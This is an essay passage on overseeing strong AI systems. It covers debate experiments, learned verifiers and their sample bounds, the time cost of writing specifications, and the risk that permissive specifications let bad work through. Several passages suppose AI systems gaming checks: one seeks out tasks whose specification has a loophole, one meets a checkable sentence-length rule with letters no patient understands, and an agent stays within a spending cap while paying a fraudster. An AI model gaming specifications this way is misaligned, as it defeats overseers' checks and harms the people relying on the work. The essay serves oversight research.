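There is modest but encouraging evidence that debate helps human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single AI adviser didn't help. Guessing would give 50%, so the debates mostly corrected misconceptions. Results were mixed when AI models judged. In one comparison, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

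*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that style alone moved human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points on average. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of four oversight methods in which debate did best, but all four succeeded less often as the supervised system got stronger.

### Learned verifiers

People can also train a verifier on examples of good and bad answers. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) consider programming tasks that are impractical to specify formally because they rely on ordinary language and unstated knowledge. A weak but trusted model, the verifier, learns to question a stronger model, the prover, whose objective differs from its own. In the prover–verifier games that Cem Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021, the prover sent only one message, but Hammond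 and Adam-Day let the two models exchange several.

Hammond and Adam-Day prove that in an ideal version of this game, the best strategies form a valid interactive proof. This requires the verifier to minimise its worst error over all possible inputs, but in practice it learns from a limited set. In their main experiment, GPT-4o was the prover and GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether Python programs met their descriptions. The best protocols raised the verifier's accuracy by about 11% compared with training it alone. Changing the training method also made the lone verifier much more accurate, so interaction may account for less of the improvement. They warn that their method should not, in its current form, "be understood as guaranteeing safety".

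Every program in that experiment came with tests, which supplied the labels. The verifier therefore still depended on a specification, but one spread over thousands of examples instead of written as a rule. Learning from examples helps when people can recognise good answers but can't define them. However, nobody can read the rule the verifier has learned.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, work out how many examples such a verifier needs. Suppose one of |H| candidate verifiers is perfect, and people have labelled random solutions, marking the first faulty step in each bad one. To get an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

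(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

labelled solutions. For a million candidates, a 1% error rate and 99% confidence, that is about 1,840.

The error rate is an average over solutions like those in the training set, but a prover that can try again will also submit other kinds. If each faulty solution had an independent 1% chance of getting through, at least one of 100 would get through 63% of the time. A prover that learned from each rejection could do better.

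Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger kind of verifier, which on most problems accepts no faulty solution, however the prover found it. If each problem has only a few approved solutions and the learner sees them all, the number of problems needed still grows with the logarithm of |H|. But such a verifier may reject correct solutions that differ from the approved ones. If the verifier must accept most of a large number of correct solutions and the learner sees only one per problem, the number of problems needed can grow in proportion to |H|. With a million candidates, that could mean about a million problems instead of a few thousand.

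Developers can also skip the training and have one existing model question another. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tested this in *Trust but Verify* on difficult science questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier. The verifier accepted the prover's original answer on 77% of the questions, and 84.2% of those answers were right. This can help people decide which answers need a second look, but about one in six accepted answers was wrong. On a harder test, the answers accepted by some weaker pairs were no more accurate than the rejected ones, or were less accurate. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a learned verifier's soundness as "empirical rather than guaranteed".

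### An illustration of the gain in speed

Where people do write specifications, the time this takes limits how much they can gain from AI. Suppose a job used to take a person 100 hours, and specifying it takes a fraction f of that time. If AI does the rest with no further human time, the person can finish at most 1/f times as many jobs. If f is 5%, each job takes five hours of the person's time and output rises 20-fold. If f is 50%, output only doubles.

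The rest of the work always takes some time. If checking the specification takes another five hours, the gain at 5% falls from 20 times to 10. The fraction f can also change. AI systems can draft specifications, which lowers it, but if people used to learn what a job required by doing it, the specification may need to be longer than expected. If Wentworth is right that formally specifying an app can take more work than writing it, f can be above 1, in which case output falls.

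The formula also assumes that people could have done the job themselves. Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis since 1859 without proving it, so there is no total for the human effort a proof takes, and the formula can't be applied. For problems like that, a short specification can lead to a result that people had been unable to reach.

### An illustration of accumulated risk

In the audit of 100 formal statements from Formal Conjectures, three were weaker than intended. Suppose that 3% of all specifications are too permissive and that the errors are independent. The chance that at least one of 23 specifications is too permissive is then

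1 − 0.97²³ ≈ 0.50.

With 100 specifications, the chance is about 95%.

The 3% comes from a sample of 100, which is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 8%, so it could take anywhere from nine to 69 specifications to reach an even chance. The rate for software is probably higher.

Errors in specifications are often not independent. If 23 specifications share one faulty definition, they all fail. If errors are perfectly correlated, the chance of any failure stays at 3% no matter how many specifications there are, but a failure affects all of them.

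A permissive specification does no harm if the work is good. IronFleet's servers recognised repeated requests even though their specification didn't require it. So for an honest worker, 3% is closer to an upper limit on how often a weak specification leads to bad work.

An optimizing system is more likely to rely on a weak specification because it doesn't pick specifications at random. Suppose it can attempt any of 23 hard tasks and gets the same reward for each. If any of them has a loophole, the system will tend to find it and submit that task, so the chance that its result relies on a weak specification rises from 3% towards 50%.

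### Making each specification count

One response is to prove a few narrow safety properties instead of full correctness. A comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of proving that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at the same time. This property is easy to state and feasible to prove with current methods. The commenter contrasts it with proving that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in a server elsewhere on the internet, which would require describing everything the program might affect.

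*Containment Verification* (2026) applies this response to AI agents. Its proof covers the software between the agent and the outside world, and treats the agent as a black box that might request any action. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the agent's intentions or capability. This suits agents that act through a small set of commands, such as payments or changes to files. But a rule that an agent may spend at most £1,000 a day would still let it send £1,000 to a fraudster every day. Proving a narrow property also doesn't show that the agent did anything useful, since an agent that does nothing would stay within the limit.

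Reusing a specification spreads the work of writing it over many tasks, at least for encryption, operating systems and other parts that many products share. If a team spends 40 hours on a specification and uses it for 200 tasks, that is 12 minutes per task. A world model of a power grid could similarly serve several generations of AI controllers. Ammann points out that verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems such as a crewed helicopter. An error in a shared specification affects everything that uses it, but more people also have a reason to look for errors.

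People could also read only the statements and leave the proofs to machines, as Kleppmann proposes. This makes most sense when the statement is far shorter than the proof, as in most of mathematics and in software that has to match a simpler program. But people who write proofs by hand often discover mistakes in the specification when they can't prove a step, and they would lose that chance if machines wrote the proofs. An AI prover could help them find some of these mistakes by reporting which conditions it never used and which it had to add.

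People can also combine proofs with other evidence. If tests, monitoring and inspection caught two thirds of the failures that permissive specifications let through, a 3% failure rate would fall to 1%, and the number of specifications needed for an even chance of at least one hidden failure would rise from 23 to 69. That holds only if the other checks don't miss the same failures as the specifications. Debate could also help, with one AI system looking for an output that the specification accepts but nobody would want. This mixture suits machines, medicine and other work with physical effects, where no proof covers everything. Despite his criticism, Hatfield-Dodds also favours a portfolio that includes formal verification.

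### The pull toward work that is easy to specify

Each of these responses works best where people can already say what they want, which affects what work gets done. Suppose that speeding up a database query and redesigning a confusing form each used to take 10 hours. Specifying the query takes 5% of that time, because the new version only has to give the same results faster. Specifying the form takes 50%, because someone has to watch people fill it in. With AI doing the rest, the query takes half an hour and the form takes five hours. A manager who chooses the form now gives up ten faster queries instead of one.

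Training adds to the pull toward work that is easy to check. According to Wei's "verifier's law", models improve fastest at such work, which further reduces the effort it takes. The same pull affects research programmes. ARIA chose to start with cybersecurity partly because it saw unusually strong potential there.

A manager can also keep the same task but set a requirement that is easier to check. If a hospital wants letters that patients understand, she might ask for letters with no sentence longer than 20 words, because a computer can check that. An AI system could meet this requirement with short sentences that no patient understands.

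The pull toward checkable work has some benefits. Secure software and stable power grids are worth having, and people who save time on them can spend it on work that is harder to define. In his 2023 talk, Leike said he hoped machines would eventually do all the mental labour of evaluation, leaving people to express their preferences. He added that expressing preferences is itself very hard when the task is complex.

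Specifying correctness is even harder when people disagree about what they want. A grid operator can easily write "the chance of a blackout must stay below 1% a year" as a formal specification. But someone who relies on a ventilator at home may want a much lower limit than someone who struggles to pay the electricity bill. Ammann lists this among her programme's open problems and is looking for fair ways to combine such preferences before anyone sets the limit.
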